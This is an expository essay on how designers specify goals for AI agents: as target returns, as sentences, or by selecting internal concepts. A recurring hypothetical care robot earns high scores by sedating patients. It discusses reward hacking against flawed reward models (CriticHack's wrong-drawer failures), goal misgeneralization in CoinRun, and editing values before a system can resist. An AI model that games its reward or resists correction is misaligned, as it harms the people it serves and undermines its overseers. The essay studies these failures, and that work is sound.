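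One remedy is to choose the target using the model's own predictions. *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to predict the return *g* from the current observation *o*, and chooses the *g* that maximises P(*g* | *o*) × exp(α*g*). At α = 0 this is the most probable return, and a larger α favours higher returns. On five difficult text adventure games, a model with α = 20 did about as well as one given the ideal target by hand.

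In the care example, the choice between 10 and 12 depends on whether 0.2 × exp(10α) or 0.005 × exp(12α) is larger, so the model favors 12 once α exceeds about 1.84. It will never choose 20 if it gives 20 zero probability. This keeps the robot within what the records support, but raising α also takes it from 25% sedation to 80%, a small example of how stronger selection for a high score can make a flawed score more harmful.

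Gontier and colleagues also compared four numbers that a designer might use as the target. Return-to-go had the lowest average across the five games.

| Number given as the target | Average score, as a share of the best human score |
|---|---|
| Return-to-go | 26.7% |
| Average reward per remaining step | 33.7% |
| Reward for the next action | 36.4% |
| Final score of the whole episode | 36.6% |

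The paper describes return-to-go as weaker in all the games, but its results don't support this. In *Sorcerer* return-to-go beat the next-action reward, and in *Spirit* it beat the average per remaining step by a wide margin. Much of the overall gap comes from *Enchanter*, where return-to-go scored 45 points and the other three targets scored between 175 and 235. Since all four targets are numbers computed from the same game scores, the comparison can't show whether a target written in words would have done better. It does show that how a designer summarises the same rewards can matter a good deal.

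### When the model delivers the number

Even if the designers are content with any way of reaching the total, the model may not reach it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee under three conditions. The first is coverage: from every starting state, the requested return must occur in the data with probability at least α (a different α from the one above). The second is near-determinism, which means that an action has something other than its usual result with probability at most ε. The third is that the target falls by each reward received, as it does in Chen and colleagues' procedure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has *H* steps, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

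ε × (1/α + 2) × *H*².

The care example has so far assumed ε = 0, so there is no shortfall. Suppose one action in a thousand has an unexpected result. For a request of 10, α is 0.2 and *H* is 24, so the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 7 × 576, or about 4 points. For a request of 12, α is 0.005 and the bound is about 116 points, which guarantees nothing because an episode can earn at most 24. The actual shortfall may be much smaller, but the guarantee is weakest for the high returns that designers would most like to request.

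High returns can also be extremely rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a fully deterministic example in which learning to make the right first move takes on the order of 10^(*H*/2) episodes, where *H* is the number of steps in an episode. For 24 steps, that is about a trillion episodes. More established reinforcement learning methods avoid this problem because they estimate the value of individual steps, so they can combine a good beginning from one episode with a good ending from another. Return conditioning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data. For example, if one set of records shows excellent day staff and another shows excellent night staff, a model trained only on the totals of whole episodes may never combine them.

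Similar problems appeared in practice. In one experiment, a simulated object wandered at random around a plane, earning 1 for each moment in a central region and −1 for each moment in a ring around it. Hardly any recorded path had a positive total, and return-conditioned models failed to learn to produce one. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the centre. On most of the standard benchmark datasets, the step-by-step methods performed better than return conditioning, though return conditioning did well where the recorded behaviour was already good.

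Luck causes a different kind of failure. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives the example of an agent with three actions, one of which always earns 1. Another is a gamble that earns 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5. In records of random play, a third of the episodes with a return of 1 come from this gamble, so a model asked for 1 will gamble a third of the time. Its average return is −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or about −0.17. More data won't help, because the model has correctly learned which actions were taken in episodes that earned 1, and those episodes leave out every gamble that lost.

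Paster and colleagues prove that such a model can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that an episode reached the goal reveals nothing extra about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. Ordinary returns don't meet this condition wherever luck affects the score. To fix this, they sort episodes into groups that reflect what the agent did rather than how lucky it was, and label each episode with its group's average return. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, a model using these averages won 81% of games, compared with 57% for one using ordinary returns.

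If patients varied in ways that staff couldn't control, it would help for the designers to ask the care robot for care that earns 10 on average. But a group of sedated patients can have the same average as a group of treated ones, so both sedation and treatment could still meet the request.

### Goals that no reward expresses

A return is a sum of rewards, so it can reflect only what the rewards measure. Reinforcement learning usually uses Markov rewards, which depend on the present state and action (and perhaps the next state), not on anything earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks have no such reward. One example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward makes exactly those four ways of behaving better than all others.

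In another of their cases, the care robot gives one painkiller in the morning and one in the evening, and must use drugs A and B once each, in either order. Suppose the reward depends only on the time of day and the drug, with morning rewards *m*_A and *m*_B and evening rewards *e*_A and *e*_B. The total reward is *m*_A + *e*_B or *m*_B + *e*_A on the two acceptable days, and *m*_A + *e*_A or *m*_B + *e*_B on the two unacceptable days. Both pairs add up to the same sum, so the acceptable days can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

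A target return can sometimes get around this limit on agents that maximise reward. Let A earn 0 and B earn 1 at either time. Two doses of A earn 0, two doses of B earn 2, and one of each earns 1, so a target of exactly 1 selects only the two acceptable days. The return-to-go records which drug the robot gave in the morning. If it gave B, the remaining target is 0, and only A will meet it in the evening. The designers could also help a maximising agent by adding the morning's drug to the state, so that the evening reward can depend on it.

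Abel and colleagues assume a finite environment and rules of behaviour that involve no chance. They provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, so the problem isn't confined to contrived examples. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the robot will work may therefore be unable to write one reward for it.

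In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give a qualified defence of the computer scientist Richard Sutton's hypothesis that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. They define a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They object to defining a goal as a set of acceptable ways of behaving, because two such ways may differ only in situations that never arise.

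They then prove that a Markov reward exists exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard ones for expected utility: the preference must compare any two options, contain no cycles, remain the same when both options are mixed with the same third one, and have a break-even gamble between better and worse outcomes. The fifth concerns time. It requires the value of a history *h* that begins with the step *t* to have the form

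*u*(*t* · *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*),

where γ(*t*) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. Since γ(*t*) is never negative, a first step can shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse which is better. The painkiller rule breaks this axiom, because B is the better evening drug after A, and A is the better one after B.

The theorem makes the disagreement more precise, since people can now argue about which axioms a reasonable goal must satisfy. For example, the care robot's designers might be unable to say whether an hour of severe pain is worse than a day of unconsciousness, in which case their preference would fail the first axiom. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which a Markov reward can express three kinds of goals, including those that combine several objectives or account for risk.

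Even when a preference satisfies all five axioms, the existence of a suitable reward doesn't give the designers a way to compute it. Bowling and colleagues build the reward from what the agent observes or from what its designer experiences, and the patient's pain appears in neither.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the care records, sedation and treatment at least appear as different episodes, though with the same score. In other cases, every episode fits both the intended goal and another one. The best-known example is CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

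In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward didn't favor either goal.

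A success rate alone could have made this look like partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent still collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent kept moving right past the coin instead of seeking it out, and often collected it only because it lay in the agent's path.

The CoinRun agents maximised reward and took no target return, but a return-conditioned model trained on the same levels would have the same problem. Requesting a return of 1 would select the episodes in which the character reached the coin, and in all of them it had also reached the end of the level. Neither reweighting the episodes nor requesting a more precise return would help.

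Varying the training levels does help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure, in which the agent runs past the coin, and then trained an agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth. That agent went for the coin wherever it was. The reward rule was the same as before, but some training levels now separated the coin from the end wall. The experimenters knew to separate these two concepts because they had already seen the failure.

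### The case for numbers

Still, a number has advantages over a sentence. The reward rule gives it a precise meaning, so anyone who applies the rule to the same record gets the same total. The designers can check whether the robot achieved the total they asked for without knowing how its network represents pain. The request also doesn't depend on what the network associates with words like "comfortable", as long as the rewards are computed from measurements rather than sentences.

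A target return also lets the designers ask for less than the maximum, which they can't do with an agent trained simply to maximise the score. In the care example, asking for 10 leads to much less sedation than asking for 12, and there is far more data for 10.

Mistakes in the rule can also be easy to correct. Suppose the designers notice the sedation and subtract 5 points from every episode that includes it. They can rescore the old records without collecting new ones. The 50 sedated patients who had scored 10 now score 5, and the 4 who had scored 12 now score 7. Since no sedated patient now scores 10 or more, a model retrained on the new scores will treat the patient every time it is asked for a 10.

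This correction works only because the designers thought of sedation and the records show who received it. A drug that left patients too confused to complain would still earn a full point at every check.

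## Stating a goal in words

Designers seem to need less foresight to state a goal in a sentence than to define a score for it. If they tell the care robot to keep the patient free of pain and alert enough to talk to visitors, they have ruled out a drug that causes confusion, even if they have never heard of that drug. Whether the instruction changes the robot's behavior depends on how its training linked sentences to actions, which engineers have done in several ways.

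### Episodes with captions

The most direct way to make a system accept goals in words is to train it on recorded episodes that come with a description of the task. *Text-to-Decision Agent* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this in three steps. The first is to train an encoder that compresses an episode's states, actions and rewards into one vector. Two more networks use the vector to predict rewards and next states in a different episode of the same task. The vector therefore has to capture what the two episodes share, which is how the environment responds and what it rewards, because copying the first episode's details wouldn't be enough to predict the second.

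The second step links text to these vectors. A batch of *N* episodes and their *N* descriptions gives *N*² possible pairs, of which *N* are correct. Training adjusts a pretrained text encoder until the cosine similarity is high for the correct pairs and low for the rest. The idea comes from CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. In one set of tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk in various directions. After this step, the vectors for the descriptions of those tasks formed a ring, in the same order as the angles described.

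Finally, a policy learns to act on the text vector. One version uses the sequence from *Decision Transformer* with a single item added at the front:

ψ(*l*), R̂₁, *s*₁, *a*₁, R̂₂, *s*₂, *a*₂, …

where ψ(*l*) is the vector for the description *l*. The target return is still there. The sentence picks out the task and the number sets how well to do it, a sensible division of labour when walking north and walking south earn the same reward.

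On walking directions held out of training, this version had an average return of 963. It fell to 792 without the matching step, and to 243 when the experimenters removed the text and left only the return. The better of two rival methods that also take language reached 787, and three that infer the task from experience scored between 269 and 407. Zhang and colleagues adapted all five rivals to work without demonstrations of the new task, so the results don't show whether a sentence works better than a demonstration, though a sentence takes less effort to provide.

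The new goals were also similar to the training goals. Every caption in the walking tasks has the form "Please walk toward the target direction of" followed by an angle, so a held-out goal is a new angle between ones used in training. The tasks for a simulated robot arm are more interesting, because the arm trained on "bypass wall and press button" and was tested on "bypass wall and reach goal".

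### Turning a sentence into a reward

Captioned episodes take a lot of work to produce, and a designer may have none for the task at hand. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) specified a task with only a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They used CLIP without further training. The reward at each moment is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the sentence and for an image of the simulated robot, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises it.

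The simulated robot learned five of the eight poses that Rocamonde and colleagues tried, including the splits and the lotus position, with a success rate of 100%. The simulator came with a reward function for only one of these five, standing up. One of the experimenters judged the results by eye, counting an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The success rate was 64% for "hands on hips" and 0% for "standing on one leg" and "arms crossed". The robot's round feet may make it impossible to balance on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP can't distinguish the other two poses from ordinary standing.

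The behaviour a sentence produced also depended on things unrelated to its meaning. With the simulator's original colours, the robot learned to kneel in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. Only the largest of four CLIP models could be used to train the robot to kneel at all.

A second sentence can help by describing the scene in its default state, here "a humanoid robot". Let **g** and **b** be the vectors for the goal and the default, and **s** the vector for the current picture, all of length 1. The reward becomes

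*R* = 1 − ½‖α proj(**s**) + (1 − α)**s** − **g**‖²,

where proj(**s**) is the nearest point to **s** on the line through **b** and **g**. At α = 0 this is the plain cosine. A larger α discards more of what is in the picture but irrelevant to the change from standing to kneeling, such as the background. It might discard something that matters too, so the designer has to choose α by trial.

Later tests found clear limits. *ARM-FM* (2025) tried the method on MiniGrid, a set of puzzles in which the agent, a red triangle, has to collect keys and open doors. The agent made no progress on any puzzle tried. *Reward-Zero* (2026) found that CLIP's scores rose steadily when a task made a large visible difference, but were noisy for fine work with small or half-hidden objects. The scores may also be noisy for a grimace, which is small and may be hidden by a blanket or an oxygen mask.

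Newer reward models learn from recordings of robots. The 8-billion-parameter version of *RoboReward* (2026) was the most accurate of 22 models on its makers' benchmark, where higher accuracy was associated with better robot policies. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against this model and against another, Robometer, with the instruction to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open.

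| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's own measure of the task | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

A designer who watched only the success rate would have been pleased with all three. Robometer also looked accurate. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, it ranked the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure was one in which the robot had opened the wrong drawer, this dropped to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure was higher because most failures were weak attempts that any judge would score low. On a real robot arm, policies trained in simulation against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before that training.

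Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards the policy but penalises it for straying from its original behaviour. The best such policy multiplies the original probability of each outcome by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose 10% of the care robot's early episodes end with a comfortable patient, 10% with a heavily sedated one and 80% with one in obvious distress. A model that compares the camera image with "a patient free of pain" scores the first two at 0.9 and the third at 0.1. If the multiplier is exp(2 × reward), comfort rises from 10% to 28%, and so does sedation. An outcome can spread without scoring higher than success, as long as it scores higher than the outcomes it replaces.

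The formula uses only the starting policy's episodes, so it can identify risks before training. In a second task, stacking cubes, it predicted a risk in one of three arrangements. Training then raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, but didn't raise it in the other two. To reduce such failures, the experimenters redraw each episode's images before scoring it, so that every object not named in the instruction is back in its original place. Opening the upper drawer then doesn't raise the score. This cut the rise in wrong-drawer failures to 1.9 points. This fix wouldn't help the care robot much, because the instruction does name the sedated patient.

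Another remedy is to adjust the sentence. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses a few demonstrations to search for the wording that best helps a vision-language model recognise success. This may well work, but the designer is then choosing words for their effect on a particular model, and the best wording may not be the one that states the goal most clearly to a person.

All these systems convert the sentence into a number before it reaches the policy, so a goal stated in words still specifies a reward. If a designer gives such a system the goal "a patient free of pain", the model's interpretation of that phrase defines the reward function, and the policy will pursue whatever scores highly under that interpretation.

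### Instructions a robot can ignore

A language model first learns to predict text, and further training teaches it to carry out requests. When it runs, it responds to instructions without using a separate reward. Vision-language-action models extend this to robots. They usually start from a network that already handles images and text, and learn to output movements from a camera image and an instruction.

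A robot can appear to follow instructions when it doesn't. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model trained without instructions that succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with them. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the model could usually infer the task from the objects on the table.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with "xxx", and the robot arm made nearly the same movements as before. When the experimenters removed the salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When *LA4VLA* (2026) instead paired instructions with images that didn't match them, opposite instructions no longer produced clearly different movements. A care robot trained in one hospital could likewise seem to follow instructions, as long as the usual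 request matches its usual routine.

### How words compare with returns

Words can express distinctions that a return leaves out, such as north from south or treatment from sedation, but only if the model processing the words can represent those distinctions. This is why a robot told to cross its arms just stood there. Numbers are more precise along a single scale, since plain English can't express how a comfort of 7 differs from a comfort of 8. A goal can also combine words and numbers. Zhang and colleagues captioned another set of tasks "Please run at the target velocity of" followed by a number, and the vectors for these captions fell along a line in order of speed.

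A designer can also combine descriptions to state a new goal. For example, "free of pain and awake at noon" is a goal even if no one in the records ever achieved both. Requested returns can't be combined this way, because asking for a return of both 10 and 12 doesn't describe any outcome. The system may not act on a combined description, but the bypassed wall is modest evidence that it sometimes will.

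Success is easier to check when the goal is a return than when it is a sentence. Anyone can add up the points, but someone has to decide whether a sentence has come true, and they need more information than the system's own judge has. Rocamonde and colleagues had a person watch the robot. Luo and colleagues used the simulator's data on drawer positions, which the reward models never saw, but no such data exists for pain.

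Outside the training data, a goal given as a return or as a sentence can fail without warning, because the network still produces an action for a return that nobody ever achieved, or for "xxx". One advantage of words is that a model can learn what they mean from text without having acted on them. π0.7 could in principle connect soup with spoons this way, even if no episode mentioned both. I expect sentences to generalize better than returns to new situations, but the MiniGrid puzzles are a reason not to count on it.

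### Understanding a request and acting on it

Some people expect that the pointers problem will no longer need a separate solution once models understand language well enough. Richard Ngo made this argument in the comments on Wentworth's post. He argued that an advanced AI will probably understand very well what people mean by English words, and even what a wiser version of the speaker would want those words to refer to. Naming a human concept would then be enough to find the corresponding variable in the AI's model.

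Wentworth replied that it isn't enough for an AI to understand what people want. Suppose an AI learns to maximise how often he presses a button, and he promises to press it if the AI designs a fusion power generator. Even if the AI knows what he wants, its goal still allows it to give him a design with bad side effects, as long as he won't notice them until he has pressed the button. People also have to know which variable in the AI's model represents what they want, or have some other way of making the AI's behaviour depend on that variable.

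Another commenter doubted that the AI would understand in the first place. The AI and the speaker might use the same words, "fusion power generator", for different concepts. The speaker's concept includes safety precautions, while the AI's might leave out most of the construction details and capture only the most efficient way of producing fusion. Physicists have similarly used the word "gravity" through several theories that disagree about what gravity is.

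Ngo replied that Wentworth had conflated two problems. Suppose you talk with an alien at length until you both agree on what human happiness is, but the alien doesn't care about it. Ngo suggested calling this the motivation problem, which is very different from the problem of a child who believes in ghosts. He also pointed out that what it takes to make someone act on a concept varies with the listener. One alien obeys any command it understands, a second needs rewarded examples, and a third would need brain surgery. If a pointer has to be enough to produce the right behaviour, then "pointer" just means a complete alignment plan.

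Wentworth thought the cases had more in common than that. The command has to cover everything the first alien wouldn't guess for itself, the examples have to reward the right thing in every respect that matters, and the surgeon has to find the right neurons. In each case the hard part is specifying one thing rather than something close to it. He agreed that getting the AI to follow a correct specification is a further problem.

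Ngo's distinction seems worth keeping, since a designer who confuses the two failures will try the wrong repair. A robot that lacks the concept of an alert patient needs to learn more about patients, but more knowledge won't help if the robot has the concept and acts on something else.

In practice the two can be hard to separate. One later commenter argued that language models had already settled the matter, because you can ask one for the butter and it knows you mean the butter on the table. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested something close to this by asking robots for a visible object other than the usual one. Every model tested mostly went for the usual one, even though linear probes could accurately read from the network's activations which object the instruction had named. That looks like a small version of Ngo's alien, which has the information but doesn't use it. However,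 the network's attention for the named object could stay fixed on the usual object in the image. The network encoded the word without reliably connecting it to the right object on the table, and it isn't obvious that this counts as understanding.

### Sentences that are written and sentences that are true

Prediction creates a separate difficulty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world lead people to write things and some of that writing ends up in a training set. A prompt amounts to the assumption that a certain text has come through this process. The model infers the circumstances that most probably produced the text and predicts what comes next.

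The model can infer earlier facts from later events. News that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that the treasure is there today. But the inference always starts from something observed, so a designer can condition the model on a report that the diamond is in the vault, but not on the diamond being there. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of condition, based on a report, an observation conditional.

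Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, wrote that there is no single solution. This was a good prediction, since documents with such titles rarely contain one. When the prompt also described the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote, "This report presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem". The result was text presented as a solution, with no way of knowing whether it was the best attempt the model could make.

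Fiction is a related problem, because a description of a textbook that solves alignment, complete with endorsements, could also fit an April Fools' joke. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on further evidence that the text is still online on other days, that independent experts have analysed it, and that researchers have signed statements supporting it. Training on documents marked with their date and web address would also help. However, people can fake or mislabel any of this evidence.

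The care robot's designers might use a model of hospital records to predict what care precedes the note "patient free of pain". Suppose staff sedate 10% of patients and treat the rest. As before, a good report (here, the note) follows 90% of treatments and 99% of sedations, while treatment leaves 90% of patients free of pain and sedation only 30%. If the designers could condition on the patient being free of pain, the model would predict sedation 0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 3.6% of the time. If they condition on the note, it predicts sedation 0.1 × 0.99 / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 10.9% of the time, about three times as often.

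More evidence of the same kind makes this worse. Suppose the notes are independent given the type of care. A patient whose chart has 24 good notes in a row then has a 52% chance of being sedated, because treated patients are far more likely to complain at least once. A different kind of evidence helps. If 90% of treated patients and 10% of sedated ones are chatting with a visitor at noon, one good note and a record of the chat lower the chance of sedation to 1.3%. The designers do best to ask for evidence that would be unlikely if the note were misleading, which requires some idea of how it might mislead.

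Asking for too much can make a description less believable. If a record describes major surgery, no pain, full alertness and no drugs, the most likely explanation is that someone filled in the wrong chart. On a larger scale, Hubinger and colleagues worry that a very improbable request may lead the model to assume that something strange produced the text.

They think well-chosen conditions might be enough to make a predictor useful for some work, such as predicting what careful human researchers would write. But they accept that using one directly to plan actions would probably require access to what it has inferred about the hidden state of the world. Steering a model through its internal representations is an attempt to reach that information, which prompting doesn't try to do. Their analysis assumes a model that really is a predictor, and they are unsure how well that describes models after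 training on human feedback.

### Published specifications of behaviour

Developers of language models now state goals in words on a large scale. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which among other things ranks instructions by who gave them, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. These documents cover situations that no one could score in advance, and outsiders can read and criticise them more easily than a reward function.

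In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, the principles in a document of this kind supply the criteria for judging the model's answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the model on those judgements. As in the drawer experiment, a judge is given a sentence and produces a number. Hubinger and colleagues count such training, when it penalises departures from the original model, as another way of conditioning a predictor. On that view, it selects answers that a judge would find consistent with the document, some of which may not actually be consistent with it. For example, answers that only sound honest can become more common along with honest ones if both score above the clumsy answers they replace.

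Recent tests suggest how far a model's interpretation of a goal can stray from the words. For example, most of Canavan and colleagues' methods sorted political statements by leaning when the question was about accuracy. The robot experiments suggest a stricter check for a written rule, which is to replace it with its opposite and then with nonsense. If the model behaves the same in all three cases, it is following a habit that the rule happens to describe. The drawer experiment suggests that a rising rate of compliance isn't enough, and that evaluators should count near misses separately, with a measure the judge never sees. The results of both checks hold only for the model as tested, since further training can change what the rule's words select.

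## Selecting a goal among a system's internal representations

When designers state a goal in words, the concepts those words invoke depend on what the system learned to associate with them in training. Designers who could see inside the network might instead select a concept directly. In 2024, the alignment researcher Seth Herd named a family of such proposals "goals selected from learned knowledge". The system first learns about the world by any method that works, and the designers then choose its goal from the representations it has formed.

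Herd compares the task to explaining kindness to an alien who shares no language with us. We could show it many scenes of people helping each other, but it might learn a related idea instead, such as charity with a hint of contempt. If we could read the alien's mind, we could wait until it thought of kindness and signal "that one". Training by reward resembles showing it scenes. Herd also expects training on prediction to produce better concepts to choose from than training by reward, because a reward is one number for a whole outcome, while prediction errors correct the network on many details at once.

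Plain-language instructions to a language-model agent also select a goal from concepts the model has already learned. Herd excludes constitutional AI because it works through reinforcement learning, but that exclusion is hard to justify if, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, such training can itself select from what the model has learned. Unlike these methods, proposals that use internal representations require someone to find the concept in the network.

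### Retargeting the search

Wentworth (2022) makes the simplest internal proposal, which he calls retargeting the search, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The proposal assumes that the network contains a concept for what the designers want, such as the user's intention, and a general-purpose search process that takes a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it. The designers find both and write the concept into the place where the search process holds its goal.

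The method's main attraction is that it would remove the inner alignment problem, in which training rewards one goal but produces a system that pursues another, as happened in CoinRun. Designers would instead set the goal directly, though they would still have to decide what it should be. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligent system, because a target that was only slightly wrong could be fatal.

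He also expects the work to be messier than the outline. The designers would probably have to build the target from the network's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made. They would have to repeat the operation during training so that a half-formed search process didn't settle on another goal first. Some targets may be hard to express this way, and he guesses that the user's intention or imitating a human would be easier to express than human values. In *The Plan* (2023), the route to alignment he hopes for still ends with this step, after research on agency and abstraction has made it possible to read a network's concepts reliably.

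Designers could also write the search themselves. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) suggests running a hand-written search over a world model that people have learned to interpret, and choosing the search's target from the concepts they find in the model. V-JEPA 2 already has roughly half of this, because its planner is hand-written and doesn't have to be located inside the network. But the planner's target is a whole scene, and the operator can't tell it to match one concept in the scene and ignore the rest.

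### Editing what a system values

Steven Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023) describes a version for model-based reinforcement learners, which have a world model and a value function that scores each thought or plan the system considers.

He begins with a person. Suppose someone you admire more than anyone says that the moon is wonderful, and you take it to heart. You would probably look at the moon more, you might collect pictures of it, and you would oppose a villain who planned to blow it up. As a simple model, Byrnes treats the value of a thought as a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it,

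*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …,

where *v*ᵢ is the value of concept *i* and *w*ᵢ is its share of the thought. Raising the value of "the moon" therefore raises the value of a poster of the moon and of a plan to go there.

The designers would let an AI system learn until it had the concept they wanted. Byrnes's example is human flourishing. They would evoke the concept, perhaps with a video in which a character says "human flourishing", and record which neurons become active. They would then edit the value function so that this pattern scored very high, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (Herd, 2023) describes the last step as setting the weights from the system's learning part to the part that steers or criticises.

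Suppose the care robot's designers assign a value of 1 to the concept "patient free of pain" and 0 to everything else. Suppose also that when the robot considers a plan, each concept's activation equals the probability that the plan will bring it about. Treatment then scores 0.9 and sedation 0.3, so the robot treats the patient. But the designers may have located the concept by recording the network's activity while it watched a video of nurses saying "she's free of pain". If they found the concept of someone saying that the patient is free of pain, treatment scores 0.9 and sedation 0.99, so the robot sedates the patient.

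Byrnes accepts that this could happen. He proposes checking a candidate concept before using it, by studying when its neurons are active and what they connect to. The difficulty is also part of his reason for choosing human flourishing over a goal such as "I am being helpful". To find the concept of being helpful, the designers would have to catch the system being sincerely helpful, and they can't tell from its behaviour whether it is sincere. The system can learn the concept of flourishing, however, by watching people.

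He doesn't expect such a system to fool itself into believing that people are flourishing, because a plan to deceive itself is also a thought, which the system would score with its current values. A moon lover would get little satisfaction from a plan to tape a paper circle to the ceiling and forget that it wasn't the moon. This argument seems right, but it protects the care robot's patient only if the designers found the concept of pain and not the concept of a report.

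Setting the value of everything else to zero creates a practical problem. A robot that places no value on a charged battery will recharge only if it works out each time that recharging helps the patient. Byrnes thinks real systems need to store some value for useful steps such as recharging. He suggests letting the old values fade while value spreads from the chosen concept to whatever serves it. The robot might then come to value some of those steps for their own sake, and he can only hope that it still values the original concept much more.

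The edit must also be timed carefully, after the system understands the concept but before it is able and willing to resist. Byrnes called the plan mediocre and said he didn't know whether it would lead to a good future. By the end of 2025, in *My AGI safety research*, he thought it had severe problems that might not be solvable. His main concern was that the system keeps learning after the edit, which may change what the chosen concept covers.

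### What capable agents must have learned

Both plans need a world model that contains concepts, but some successful agents have no part designed as a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned one anyway.

Their theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent sees the current state in full, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. The probabilities that govern the environment never change. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent follows a fixed rule without chance, and for every goal its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let *P* be the true probability that a given action leads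 from one state to another. Someone who sees only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then compute an estimate *P̂* with

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method offers the agent either-or goals. Suppose an agent can pull a lever ten times, and its goal is to get either at least seven successes or fewer than seven, using its first move to commit to one option. If it is good at achieving goals, its first move shows whether the lever works more or less than about 65% of the time. Repeating this with other thresholds narrows down the lever's success rate.

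For an even chance (*P* = 0.5) and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 0.011 when it can handle 5,001. The bound is less informative for rare events. If a drug causes a reaction in one patient in a thousand, the bound at 51 steps is about 0.007, nearly seven times the probability, so a capable agent may have learned almost nothing about the reaction.

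Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that aim only at the next state. Such an agent can act perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, even though the agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

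The theorem is strong evidence that an agent can't be good at long and varied tasks without having learned how its environment works, but it is much less useful for selecting a concept. The recovered model comes from the agent's choices, not its activations, and uses states that the researchers defined, so it doesn't show where or in what terms the network represents anything. Richens and colleagues add that an agent may contain a world model and not plan with it. They also assume that the agent sees everything in its environment, so the proof doesn't cover a variable like the patient's pain, which the care robot has to infer.

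### Whether there is a search to retarget

Commenters on Wentworth's post objected to his proposal's assumption about search. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought that trained systems would probably not work by general-purpose search. A system might compare ten plans, or a million, and choose the best one, but most of the work would be in coming up with the plans. Changing the target used for the final choice wouldn't change how the system came up with them.

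His example was A*, a search algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal to decide which routes to explore first. Good estimates are often specific to one goal. Another commenter made the same point about the chess program Stockfish, which searches quickly because it estimates which positions are likely to win. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, those estimates and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

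Wentworth answered that a system can generate such estimates automatically by dropping some constraints. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the remaining distance is a straight line, and this estimate works for any two points in any maze. He also pointed to people, who take on new jobs all the time and work out how to do them. He admitted that most people act on habit most of the time.

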